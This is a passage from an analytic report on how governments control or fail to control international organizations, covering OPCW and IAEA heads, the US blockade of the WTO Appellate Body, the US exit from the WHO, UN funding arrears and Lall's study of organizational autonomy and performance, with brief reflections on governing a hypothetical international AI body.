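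The lack of a rival candidate also helped Bustani win renewal in 2000. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some members had accepted his renewal only because nobody else was available. In 2002 the United States avoided that problem by asking members to dismiss him before choosing a successor.

An attempt by member states to remove an official shows that the official displeased them, not that the official failed. The IAEA existed to provide conclusions like ElBaradei's about Iraq. Researchers who infer slack from members' punishments, as Heldt and colleagues did with budget and staff cuts, risk counting good work as misconduct.

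### Ambition as a form of control

A government can put pressure on an official without dismissing him if it can help to give or deny him another job he hopes for. American officials tried something similar with Bustani before they called a vote. They suggested that Brazil reassign him, and Bolton says he offered a "gracious and dignified exit" if Bustani resigned. His own government's support mattered because Bustani had spent most of his career in Brazil's foreign service, and he returned to it after his dismissal.

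Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the current example, has been running for UN Secretary-General while leading the IAEA. A candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). These governments also sit on the IAEA's Board. The agency's work includes inspections in Iran, a central concern for Washington, and monitoring the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupies. ElBaradei could keep his IAEA post despite American opposition because he had other supporters, but any permanent member that Grossi offends could block his UN candidacy.

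The Council had still not chosen a successor to António Guterres by 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before his term was due to end. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Grossi had seven votes in favor and eight against in the Council's tenth informal poll, with three of the votes against him coming from permanent members. Diplomats were paying more attention to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and some were discussing a caretaker.

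There is no public evidence that Grossi changed an inspection report to help his candidacy. The poll does not settle the matter, because the ballots were secret and the three permanent members may have opposed him for reasons unrelated to the IAEA. But the incentive exists whether or not he acted on it. Outsiders would find such a change hard to detect because, unlike a dismissal, softening a sentence in a report does not require a vote, and an official can do it without anyone else knowing why.

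Another candidate, Ivonne Baki, proposed limiting the next Secretary-General to a single five-year term, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. She argued that the Secretary-General could then make difficult decisions without worrying about re-election. A similar limit at the IAEA would have spared ElBaradei the 2005 contest, but it would not affect an official who, like Grossi, wants to lead a different organization. Barring executive heads from other international posts for several years after they leave would reduce the incentive to seek another post while in office, though it might discourage some capable people from taking the job.

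## The WTO Appellate Body, the WHO and the UN: blocking, leaving and withholding money

José Bustani's dismissal gave the OPCW a new director-general but did not change its mandate. A government that objects to what a whole organization does needs to do more than replace its head. It can refuse consent that the organization depends on, leave, or stop paying. The United States has recently blocked the WTO's appeals tribunal, left the WHO and withheld money from the UN.

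### How one member stopped the WTO's appeals

If one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules and talks fail, a panel of trade experts hears the case. From 1995 to 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms and heard appeals in groups of three. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member objected, including the winner. But the WTO could fill a seat only by consensus, so any member could block an appointment.

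Under the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a case could block the ruling (Hart and Murrill, 2021, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). A reform then made the adoption of rulings nearly automatic, which made them enforceable but also almost impossible to overturn. This gave the Appellate Body the kind of freedom that unanimity gave the secretariat in the earlier five-member example.

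The fullest version of the American complaint is USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), from the Office of the US Trade Representative. USTR alleged seven kinds of procedural breach, including these:

| American charge | Defense |
|---|---|
| From 2011, appeals routinely took longer than the 90 days the treaty allows | Cases were complex and staff were few |
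| Members finished cases after their terms had expired | The treaty does not address this, and it let the Appellate Body write its own procedures |
| Panels had to follow earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to | Consistent rulings make trade rules secure and predictable |
| The Appellate Body reinterpreted countries' own laws, which the United States considers a question of fact | The meaning of a law is a legal question |

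The charge about deadlines is the strongest, because the treaty makes no exception to the 90-day limit and some appeals took more than a year. Hart and Murrill suggest the United States minded the lack of consultation as much as the delay. Before 2011, the Appellate Body had asked both sides to agree to an extension.

The disputes over substance are harder to judge. Countries may put an extra duty on goods that a foreign company "dumps", or sells abroad below their normal price. Suppose the normal price is $10 and the company exports one item at $8 and another at $12. On average, it is not dumping. American officials used a method called zeroing, which counts the first sale as $2 of dumping and the second as zero, so they would still find dumping. The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing. USTR replied that the treaty does not prohibit the method and has more than one permissible interpretation.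 Judges deciding a case under a vague text will add something to it whichever way they rule, so the losing government can nearly always call the result drift.

WTO staff may have contributed to the Appellate Body's independence. *Who Guards the Guardians of the System?* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2021) argues that the secretariat has more influence over disputes than the staff of any comparable tribunal, since it helps to select panelists, advises them and drafts rulings. According to *The Role of the Secretariat in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Pauwelyn, 2019), governments set up the secretariat's legal division in the 1980s to deal with panels that had "gone rogue". If this is right, governments gave the secretariat more power by using it to control the panels. But much of the evidence for the secretariat's influence comes from a statistical comparison of writing styles, and a reply, *Are the Fingerprints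 of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, objects that style does not reveal who made the decisions.

The United States was also unhappy about how often other members challenged it and won. By USTR's count, members had filed 155 cases against it, more than a quarter of the total, and by some estimates up to 90 percent of the cases they pursued led to a finding against it. A critic argued in *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) that USTR wanted WTO tribunals to let the Trump administration keep its protectionist measures.

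However, the US complaint was partly about drift, and some other WTO members shared it. The United States objected to the Appellate Body's procedures even in cases it won, such as a 2011 dispute over Chinese tires. USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body*, a web page listing US complaints, includes a 2003 proposal by the United States and Chile for more "member control" over disputes. Jennifer Hillman, an American whom the Obama administration had declined to support for reappointment to the Appellate Body, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of dispute settlement had contributed to an imbalance in the WTO.

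### Appeals into the void

The Obama administration opposed two reappointments and one new candidate to the Appellate Body, but let the WTO fill the seats with other people. The Trump administration blocked every appointment as terms ran out. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving only one of the three members needed to hear an appeal (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020)). The Biden administration continued the block.

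A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a tribunal that has no judges. The panel's ruling then has no legal force, and the WTO cannot authorize the winner to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In effect, the block restored the GATT rule that let the loser veto a ruling.

China, Brazil, the European Union and others created a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They did not need American consent, because the WTO's dispute rules already allowed countries to settle a case by arbitration. By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members but had resolved only two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argued that its main value lay in its members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to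 the defunct Appellate Body. That promise does not help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples of overreach by the Appellate Body from 2000 to 2019. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a dispute panel on new American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

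It had already done so that year. On 30 January a panel ruled that tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules by rewarding companies for using domestic content (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, whose seats it was keeping empty. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth 2026) reported the appeal and Washington's 95th refusal to fill those seats.

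Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis. In the two years to March 2026, members settled eight disputes themselves and adopted panel reports in five others without an appeal. But a government that expects to lose can bargain harder when it knows it can veto the ruling, so a settlement doesn't prove that the system worked as well as before.

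The block stopped the conduct the United States objected to by stopping all appeals, but it did not produce a tribunal that met its deadlines or read treaties more narrowly. Members began reform talks in December 2018 to prevent the loss of the quorum, and eight years later they were still discussing options such as making panel rulings final. As the most frequent defendant, the United States has less reason than most members to hurry. But the block also hurts the United States as a complainant. It had filed 124 complaints by mid-2021, more than any other member, and countries that lose to it can also appeal to a body that cannot hear the case.

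Smaller exporting countries probably lose most, since they can rarely hurt a large economy by retaliating. According to the law firm Freshfields, some members have changed their laws so they can impose sanctions without WTO permission. Governments created the dispute system partly to avoid such retaliation.

### The United States leaves the WHO

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO, alleging that it had mishandled COVID-19 and other health crises. The United States had provided about 18 percent of the WHO's funding, according to Daily Maverick's *WHO chief to cut costs, reset priorities after US exit, document shows* (2025). The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. When the United States joined in 1948, it had reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for that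 fiscal year. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) reports that the United States left with about $260 million of its 2024 and 2025 dues unpaid.

The WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. It also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. These figures come from *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reporting. The $1.1 billion cut is close to the American share of the previous budget, which was about $1.2 billion (18 percent of $6.8 billion). But other donors were also giving less, so the American withdrawal does not explain the whole cut.

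China promised $500 million over five years in May 2025. Seventeen months later, 林 found no record of any payment. Even if China pays in full, it will contribute $200 million to each two-year budget, less than a fifth of the cut.

The American complaint was only partly about drift. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, said the WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan about the Wuhan outbreak in late 2019. If officials ignored it out of deference to China, which claims Taiwan, the problem was closer to capture by a member. Leaving is a poor remedy for capture because the organization loses a member powerful enough to resist it. China has since put forward a public health official, Song Li, to be the next director-general, and the United States will have no vote.

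Threatening to withdraw money can change more than actually withdrawing it. In 1989, for instance, the American threat was enough to bring about a compromise over Palestinian membership of the WHO. A government that has already left and stopped paying has little to bargain with except an offer to return.

The cuts may have corrected some mission creep. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the WHO's board in February 2026 that the cuts were an opportunity to focus on its core mission. He also asked members to keep raising their fees until fees covered half the budget, so that the WHO would no longer be "a contractor to the biggest donors". If members do so, the next large donor that threatens to leave will have less influence.

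By September Tedros was saying that the WHO was not in crisis and would not need another round of cuts (RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026)). The WHO survived mainly by shrinking, which hurt its former staff, its remaining members and people who relied on programs it could no longer afford.

### Sixty-six more organizations

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from another 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them, from the UN's climate convention and its Population Fund to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The order followed a review by the secretary of state, but it does not explain what each body had done wrong.

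The White House said many of the 66 organizations promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). For the climate convention, at least, this is an objection to the organization's purpose, not to drift from it. Governments created the convention to limit climate change, so its staff would have to abandon their mandate to satisfy the United States. Withdrawal makes sense for a government that rejects an organization's purpose, but it gives the staff no reason to change anything.

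Some of the UN bodies on the list have no separate membership to give up. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is part of the UN Secretariat. The order therefore defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

### The UN's cash crisis

The United States remains in the UN itself and keeps its Security Council veto, but it has refused to pay dues it owes. It is assessed 22 percent of the regular budget, which covers the UN's ordinary running costs. According to Massoud (2026), in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, a UN official said in January 2026 that the country owed more than $4.6 billion in total, including $2.2 billion for the regular budget and $1.9 billion for current peacekeeping missions. That was about 95 percent of what all members owed. More than 150 of the 193 members had paid in full for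 2025.

Members have often paid late. The UN may not borrow from banks, so it used to slow its spending until the money arrived. Outright refusal to pay is more dangerous, and an old accounting rule made it worse. Suppose the UN billed its members $100 and received $77, roughly the proportion it collected in 2025. It could spend only $77, but the rule counted the other $23 as unspent and credited it to members, including those who had not paid, against a later bill. If the next budget was also $100, the UN could bill only $77, and if members again paid 77 percent, it would receive $59. Secretary-General António Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle".

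On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on returning unspent money (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026)). For a four-year trial, the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN would otherwise have had to return $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the UN to a boat, saying that the change would get it to the coast for repair but did not make it fit to keep sailing. He expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion in arrears at the end of the year if no more payments arrived.

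Predictions of collapse have so far been premature. In January Guterres warned that regular-budget cash could run out by July, and in July Ramanathan said it would last until the end of August. The UN was still operating in October, when Guterres presented the next budget. Officials who need money have a reason to name an early date, but the UN had also made its cash last longer by spending less.

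Many of the savings come from UN80, a cost-cutting program that Guterres started in March 2025. He first asked for $3.7 billion for 2026, then lowered the request to $3.24 billion and proposed cutting the Secretariat from 13,809 posts to 11,594 (Voice of Vienna's *UN Chief Slashes 2026 Budget, Warns Organization Faces 'Race to Bankruptcy'*). The final budget was $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than in 2025, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*. For 2027 Guterres proposed a further cut of 1.2 percent. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that UN80 will continue, with some posts abolished or downgraded and some staff relocated.

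Agencies that depend on voluntary contributions are shrinking faster. UNHCR, the refugee agency, had 16,126 budgeted posts in 2025 and plans to have 8,540 in 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts*).

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said "the days of blank checks to the UN are over" and that the administration was cutting ideological waste and bureaucracy. Withholding money worked if the aim was a smaller UN, but it was much less useful for changing what the UN does, because UN officials and the other members decided what to cut. In his reduced proposal for 2026, Guterres made the largest cuts to administration and support services and let the human rights office keep expanding its regional hubs, which is probably not what a government worried about ideological programs would have chosen.

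Countries that had paid their dues in full got a smaller organization for their money. In October India called the level of unpaid dues unacceptably high and peacekeeping finances even more worrying (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). Members that fall far enough behind can lose their General Assembly vote, as Venezuela has, but losing it would not affect the American veto in the Security Council.

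### What an organization can replace

The effect of each tool depended on whether the organization could replace what it lost from another source. Money is the easiest to replace, at least in principle. The WHO can ask its other members for higher contributions, and UNESCO survived two American departures before the United States announced a third, mentioned in NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*. The UN is in a weaker position because it cannot borrow or sell anything on the scale of its budget. An agency funded by fees for its services, such as WIPO, hardly needs members' contributions.

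A country's participation is harder to replace when the organization's work depends on that country. Other WTO members can arbitrate among themselves, but they cannot make the United States accept a ruling. Members also lose more by leaving when they value what the organization provides. A government that left a monopoly AI body might lose access to frontier AI, so its threat to leave would be less credible than the American threat to leave the WHO.

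If a treaty requires every member's agreement, one member can block even a wealthy organization, which cannot buy that member's consent or get it from another member. A monopoly AI body's authority to run its systems could expire every few years unless members renewed it, regardless of the body's income. But if renewal required consensus, as appointments to the Appellate Body do, any one government could shut the body down or demand favors for its vote. Requiring the approval of two thirds of members would avoid that problem and still let any group of more than a third stop the body.

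## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The United States could stop the WTO's appeals alone, but it needed other governments' votes to remove José Bustani from the OPCW and found too few allies to block Mohamed ElBaradei at the IAEA. Voting rules explain part of the difference. The table also compares the cases by money, knowledge, leadership and agreement among members.

| Case | Own revenue | Exclusive knowledge | Ambitious leader | Division among members | Members' strongest remaining tool | Outcome |
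|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN refugee agency; UN Secretariat in Rwanda | None | Some, from field staff | No | Little; few governments wanted to do more | Money, troops and mandates | Officials failed their missions without escaping control |
| IMF | Loan interest, later also investments | Strong over small borrowers, weak over the United States | Not decisive | Varies by borrower | Votes on quotas and gold; American pressure | Wide freedom in ordinary loans, less where the United States has a strong interest |
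| World Bank under McNamara | Bonds and interest for most loans, none for soft loans | Considerable | Yes | Little over growth, more over Vietnam | Capital increases and soft-loan contributions | Rapid growth, mostly with members' approval |
| European Patent Office | Fees | Little; many delegates run patent offices | Yes | Some, but a majority backed the president | Choice of president | President completed an extended term; judges restrained him more than members did |
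| Triborough Bridge Authority | Tolls | Strong: plans and engineers | Yes | Officials rarely united against Moses | State law, with the bondholders' agreement | Independent for decades, merged in 1968 |
| Intelsat | User charges | Strong at first, later shared | Yes, in the 1980s | Only the United States dissented | Licensing competitors | Lost its monopoly; privatized in 2001 |
| OPCW and IAEA | Little or none | Strong, from access to sites | Yes | OPCW: many abstained. IAEA: most backed its head | Dismissal or refusal of a new term | Bustani dismissed, ElBaradei reappointed |
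| WTO Appellate Body, WHO and UN | Little or none | Some | Not decisive | The United States against most others | Blocking appointments, leaving, withholding dues | Appeals stopped; the WHO and UN shrank |

Many of these entries are judgments. The column on leaders is probably the least reliable, because people tend to call a leader ambitious after seeing his organization grow.

### Who defied a powerful opponent?

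Most of the World Bank's growth under McNamara is weak evidence of independence, because its members wanted that growth anyway. Better evidence comes from officials who persisted despite powerful opposition, as Robert Moses did under a series of mayors and Benoît Battistelli did at the European Patent Office after the Council's demands of 2016. ElBaradei contradicted the American government over Iraq and kept his job. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States for years.

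These four share no single resource. Moses and Battistelli had their own revenue, but ElBaradei and the Appellate Body did not. Moses and ElBaradei had information their overseers could not easily get elsewhere, whereas many of Battistelli's supervisors ran patent offices and the larger WTO members employed their own trade lawyers. The Appellate Body had no dominant leader. Some of these advantages were also present in the cases where members won. Intelsat had its own revenue, and Bustani had expert inspectors.

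In all four cases, the opponents could not gather enough support to stop the officials under the rules in force at the time. That is close to a truism, so the reasons are more informative, and they varied. New York's politicians wanted the roads and federal money that Moses could deliver. Many of Battistelli's supervisors came from offices that shared the renewal fees. ElBaradei's supporters thought he had been right. The WTO's voting rules protected the Appellate Body's rulings.

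### Does expertise free a secretariat?

Bustani's dismissal shows that expertise alone does not make a secretariat independent. His inspectors could enter sites that most governments could not, yet he lost his post less than two months after the United States asked him to resign.

Expertise gives officials more power over the people who depend on them than over the governments that supervise them. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the World Bank's expertise gave it far more influence over development policy than its share of aid would suggest, and that UNHCR's status as an expert allowed it to make life-and-death decisions about refugees without consulting them. The US Congress could cut the Bank's budget, and it got the promise it wanted about Vietnam, while refugees had no such power over UNHCR.

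ElBaradei is only an apparent counterexample. What his inspectors knew about Iraq protected him because they were no longer the only ones who knew it. By 2005, it was widely known that they had been right.

Officials must also want to use their expertise. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024) compared nine secretariats. It scored their formal autonomy on eight indicators, including permanent contracts, research departments and sources of income, and used interviews with 124 people to judge whether staff promoted their own policies or waited for requests. One official at the International Labour Organization (ILO) said that members could not do without its expertise. Another said "we are the pen holders, we do as told". The ILO, UNESCO and the OECD (a policy organization of mostly rich countries) all combined considerable formal autonomy with a passive style.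 But international officials benefit from appearing neutral, so some may have described themselves as more obedient than they are.

Expertise seems to matter more when members disagree. In *Under What Conditions Does Bureaucracy Matter in the Making of Global Public Policies?* (2022), Ege, Bauer and colleagues studied 17 decisions at four UN agencies and found that the staff had influenced 11. Even a secretariat with little formal autonomy could influence a decision if the problem was technically complex and members disagreed about it. For example, after the Rana Plaza factories in Bangladesh collapsed, ILO staff published a report on gaps in the rules for global supply chains. In 2016 the organization adopted a resolution asking the staff to review its labor standards, as they had wanted. But the ILO's members still had to approve the text, so the case doesn't show that the staff could have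 resisted governments determined to stop them.

### Does own revenue?

Moses ran the same agency through two attempts to remove him, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In 1934–35 he had no toll income and needed federal money, yet Franklin Roosevelt's administration failed to force him out. In 1968 he had plenty of toll income, but Governor Rockefeller succeeded. By then Moses had lost much of his public support, and his revenue had become a reason for the state to take over the agency.

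Having its own revenue protects an organization against a cut in its yearly budget, but not against most other tools governments can use. The United States licensed competitors to Intelsat even though Intelsat earned income from its users. The World Bank raised money by selling bonds, but this did not protect it from Congress.

Staff can also be assertive without an independent income. In the comparison by Jörgens and colleagues, UNHCR was formally weak and relied on about twenty donor countries, but its staff were willing to take positions those donors disliked. IMF staff were assertive too, and one said that colleagues "think they could make the decisions themselves". The IMF had independent financing, but it also had permanent staff, strong research departments and some power to penalize members, so we can't tell from this case how much the financing contributed to its staff's assertiveness.

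Ege and colleagues found that formal powers and resources made little difference to whether staff influenced a decision. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of an agency having its own revenue, because all four agencies they studied rely mainly on contributions.

### When both together are enough

A more cautious claim is that a secretariat with both its own revenue and exclusive knowledge becomes independent only when its members are divided or benefit from the arrangement. Triborough fits this well. It had both, and many people who could have restrained Moses were getting contracts, fees or finished roads from him.

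The IMF offers broader evidence for the point about division. Copelovitch (2014) studied its lending to 47 countries from 1984 to 2003. In his model, the five largest shareholders (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and France) control lending decisions in practice. He found that the staff's autonomy depended on both how much these governments disagreed about a loan and how strongly they cared about it. Members who agree may therefore still leave the staff alone on matters they consider unimportant. Copelovitch concluded that the IMF is "neither the servant of its member-states nor its own master".

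Intelsat is a problem for the claim. It had its own revenue and, at first, a technology that few others could match. Nearly all its owners profited from the monopoly and defended it. But shared profits protect an organization only if they satisfy every member that can act alone, and the United States was able to end the monopoly by licensing a competitor without the other owners' permission.

Disagreement among members does not always help a secretariat. It left Battistelli in place at the European Patent Office because his term continued and the office kept collecting fees. The WTO's appeals tribunal, however, has no judges because members disagree and filling a seat requires everyone's consent. Bustani, at the OPCW, would also have stayed if members had done nothing, but abstentions did not count there, so a minority of members could dismiss him.

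The cases therefore support a narrower claim, that revenue and knowledge can prolong a secretariat's independence if it can keep working without a new decision by its members and no one who could stop it single-handedly wants to. The founders of a monopoly AI body would have to decide in advance whether its systems keep running or shut down when members cannot agree.

### Daily freedom and survival

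A secretariat may make most decisions without interference and still be unable to resist a government determined to change it. The IMF is an example. *The IMF's Lost Influence in the 21st Century and Its Implications*, by CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of the Fund, cites a former executive director as saying that the Board had held formal votes on 12 of its last 2,000 funding decisions, or 0.6 percent. The figure is secondhand and leaves out informal influence, but it is consistent with the staff having wide daily freedom. Yet the Fund merged its climate and gender units within eighteen months of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public complaint.

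The contrast was sharper at the WTO. Members could almost never overturn an Appellate Body ruling, but one member could deprive the body of judges. The UN Secretariat has much less freedom in its daily work, but it has so far survived its largest contributor's refusal to pay.

Battistelli's presidency is evidence that a leader can have freedom in daily decisions, but it is little evidence of whether a leader can survive a determined attempt at removal. The Council wanted him to treat staff differently but never made such an attempt. Moses survived one in 1934–35. Among the heads of international organizations, ElBaradei came closest to doing so, but the United States dropped its opposition before the Board decided.

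No international organization in the eight cases continued unchanged when united and determined members opposed it. But members were rarely united, so the cases offer few tests of whether an organization could resist them. Years of day-to-day autonomy can also make later control more expensive, as the World Bank's members found when they voted on capital increases.

### How long members took to act

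Members acted fastest against a person or a payment. They dismissed Bustani quickly, and McNamara gave Congress his promise about Vietnam within months of the House vote. Breaking Intelsat's monopoly took longer. About five years passed between Orion's application and the launch of the first private American rival. At the WTO, the United States and Chile proposed more member control over disputes in 2003, sixteen years before appeals stopped.

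Habits were harder to change. World Bank staff began to worry about the pressure to lend well over a decade before the Wapenhans review.

Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, developed a theory of how organizations depart from members' wishes and how members reform them, and tested it on the World Bank's reforms and lending from 1980 to 2000. They address the problem of long chains of delegation. Voters elect a legislature, which can instruct a government, which instructs its director on the Bank's board. The board then supervises the managers who direct the staff. A reform can stall at any link. In 1979 Congress avoided most of the chain by getting its promise directly from McNamara.

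A change in what a powerful government wanted usually prompted the action. The United States turned against Bustani as it prepared its case for invading Iraq, it left the WHO after a change of president, and Rockefeller needed money for trains. Harm to outsiders was less likely to prompt action. The independent inquiry into the UN's conduct in Rwanda reported more than five years after the genocide, and Kofi Annan, whom it criticized, remained Secretary-General. Intelsat dismissed Richard Colino without any such change in a government's aims, but he had stolen from the members themselves.

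### The limits of eight cases

These organizations attracted attention because something dramatic happened to them. An agency whose staff followed instructions for fifty years would have received far less attention, and the passive secretariats that Jörgens and colleagues describe suggest that such agencies exist. The eight cases can therefore show how independence arises or ends, but not how often it does.

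The eight cases also cannot separate the causes. Revenue, knowledge, leadership, division and the members' tools could combine in 32 ways even if each were only strong or weak, and eight cases cover at most eight of those combinations. A single counterexample can refute the claim that revenue always makes a secretariat independent, but it cannot show how much revenue usually helps. Bustani and ElBaradei faced the same challenger only three years apart, but even their cases differ in voting rules, reputation and timing.

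Triborough was a domestic agency. Hawkins and colleagues give some reason to include it, since they found that principals control domestic and international agents in similar ways, with differences "of degree rather than kind". But they also note that disagreement among principals can reach extremes in world politics that are rare in domestic politics. Moses should have been easier to stop than an international official, because one legislature could change the law governing his agency, but the US Constitution protected his bond contracts. It is hard to say which difference mattered more.

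The United States pushed harder than any other member in five of the seven international cases. Its contributions, its market and its ability to build rival satellites gave it options that few other governments have, so the cases are much weaker evidence of what other members could do.

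## Are international organizations more often weak than out of control?

Studies of dozens or hundreds of organizations are a better guide to what is typical than eight well-known cases. Most of these studies suggest that an ordinary international organization has too little freedom, money or talent, and that few escape their members' control altogether.

The most direct test, political scientist Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), found that international organizations with more autonomy perform better. Lall reasoned that they should perform worse if officials with a lot of autonomy serve themselves, as public choice theorists expect, or develop harmful habits, as Barnett and Finnemore expect.

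### Why members might do more harm than staff

Governments set up an organization because they expect to gain from acting together. Circumstances later change, and a government may see more advantage in using the organization for a narrow national purpose. A grain-exporting country, for example, might sincerely support a plan to end hunger and later discover that food aid would reduce its sales. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, because the government no longer wants to do what it first wanted.

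Lall thinks officials have weaker reasons than member states to undermine the mission. Officials who want a bigger budget are more likely to get it if donors see that their organization works, and many joined because they believed in its aims. So, on his account, capture by members is more common than drift by staff.

The argument about budgets depends on whether donors can recognize success. If results take years to appear, as they did at the World Bank, officials can get bigger budgets just by looking successful.

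### Ratings for 53 organizations

Lall collected ratings that the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments made of 53 organizations between 2008 and 2013. Most of the organizations worked on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Seven were public-private partnerships or nongovernmental bodies, and leaving them out did not change the main results. Britain and Australia each rated 41 organizations on whether they delivered results, watched their costs and were open about their work, among other things.

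Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations to measure how much autonomy each had in practice. He asked whether the permanent staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the governing body's agenda, and whether that body usually decided by simple majority, by a larger majority or unanimously. From financial accounts he added the share of contributions that came from sources other than governments and the share of income the organization earned itself. Each of the six items was worth up to one point. Lall then scored the same six features from the founding texts to measure how much autonomy they granted.

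On average, each extra point of practical autonomy went with a performance score 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for an organization's age, staff size and field offices. One point is the difference between a governing body that requires unanimity and one that decides by majority. The relationship was statistically significant for the ratings of every government except Denmark, one of the five, which had rated only 17 organizations. The autonomy set out in founding texts had no clear relationship with any government's ratings.

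The autonomy organizations had in practice often differed from what their founding rules promised. The correlation between the two was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lall reported this as statistically insignificant, but a correlation of that size across 53 organizations would normally be significant, so founding rules probably do have some effect.

Autonomy and the three other factors together accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in organizations' average performance scores. It is also uncertain whether autonomy improves performance or good performance increases autonomy. Governments may leave a successful organization alone, and private donors may prefer to give to it, which would raise its autonomy score. Lall tried to deal with this by using only the part of autonomy that he could predict from how technical an organization's work was. That method is valid only if technical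 work affects performance solely through autonomy, which he acknowledged nobody can verify. Technical organizations might also perform better because their staff are highly trained.

The statistics show that organizations with more freedom got better ratings, but they do not measure interference by governments. Lall relied on a comparison of two food agencies to argue that governments' narrow interests held the other organizations back.

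### Two food agencies

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) are both UN bodies based in Rome. Each had almost every state as a member and about 4,000 full-time staff, and founding rules that gave its secretariat wide powers. Lall's figures show how differently they turned out:

| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1945 | 1962 |
| Place among 50 rated organizations | Fifth from the bottom | Eighth from the top |
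| Who in practice proposes programs and the budget | Committees of government delegates | Staff |
| Contributions from outside governments | 12 percent | 15 percent |
| Income it earned itself | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| Administrative costs, as a share of spending | About 20 percent | 7 percent |
| Partners' spending, compared with its own | 7 times | 82 times |

The FAO's constitution tells its director-general to draft the budget and allows majority votes on most questions, but members took over the drafting and nearly always insisted on consensus. In its early years, the main Western food producers vetoed staff proposals for an emergency food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they persuaded the FAO's council to endorse guidelines that stopped food aid from displacing commercial imports. As developing countries joined in the 1960s and 1970s, they demanded more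 aid and field programs. From 1980 richer members responded by cutting, delaying or withholding their contributions.

WFP staff had more success against their largest donor, the United States. During the Cold War they won approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. In most of these cases the United States did not block consensus, because it expected to lose a board vote. The number of people receiving WFP food rose from 15 million in 1980 to an average of 97 million a year in the decade before Lall wrote.

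The history supports Lall's claim about interference, but the two agencies do different work. The number of people the WFP feeds is easy to count, while the FAO's advice on farming can take years to have any effect, and governments may ignore it. Comparing administrative costs is also misleading, because the WFP buys and transports huge quantities of food, so its office costs are a small share of the total however well its offices run. Outside income cannot explain much of the contrast, because neither agency had a lot of it.

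### Partners and technical work

Lall attributes practical autonomy to two things. One is alliances with outside groups, such as charities, companies and other international organizations. These groups help most when they work jointly with the organization, share its goals and have ample resources of their own. The WFP distributed food through about 1,250 nongovernmental organizations. Some of them, including CARE and Save the Children, lobbied in Washington for the WFP's practice of buying food in or near the countries that needed it. The US government had long opposed this practice because shipping food from the United States helped to dispose of farm surpluses. By contrast, more than half of the FAO's partnerships involved no joint work.

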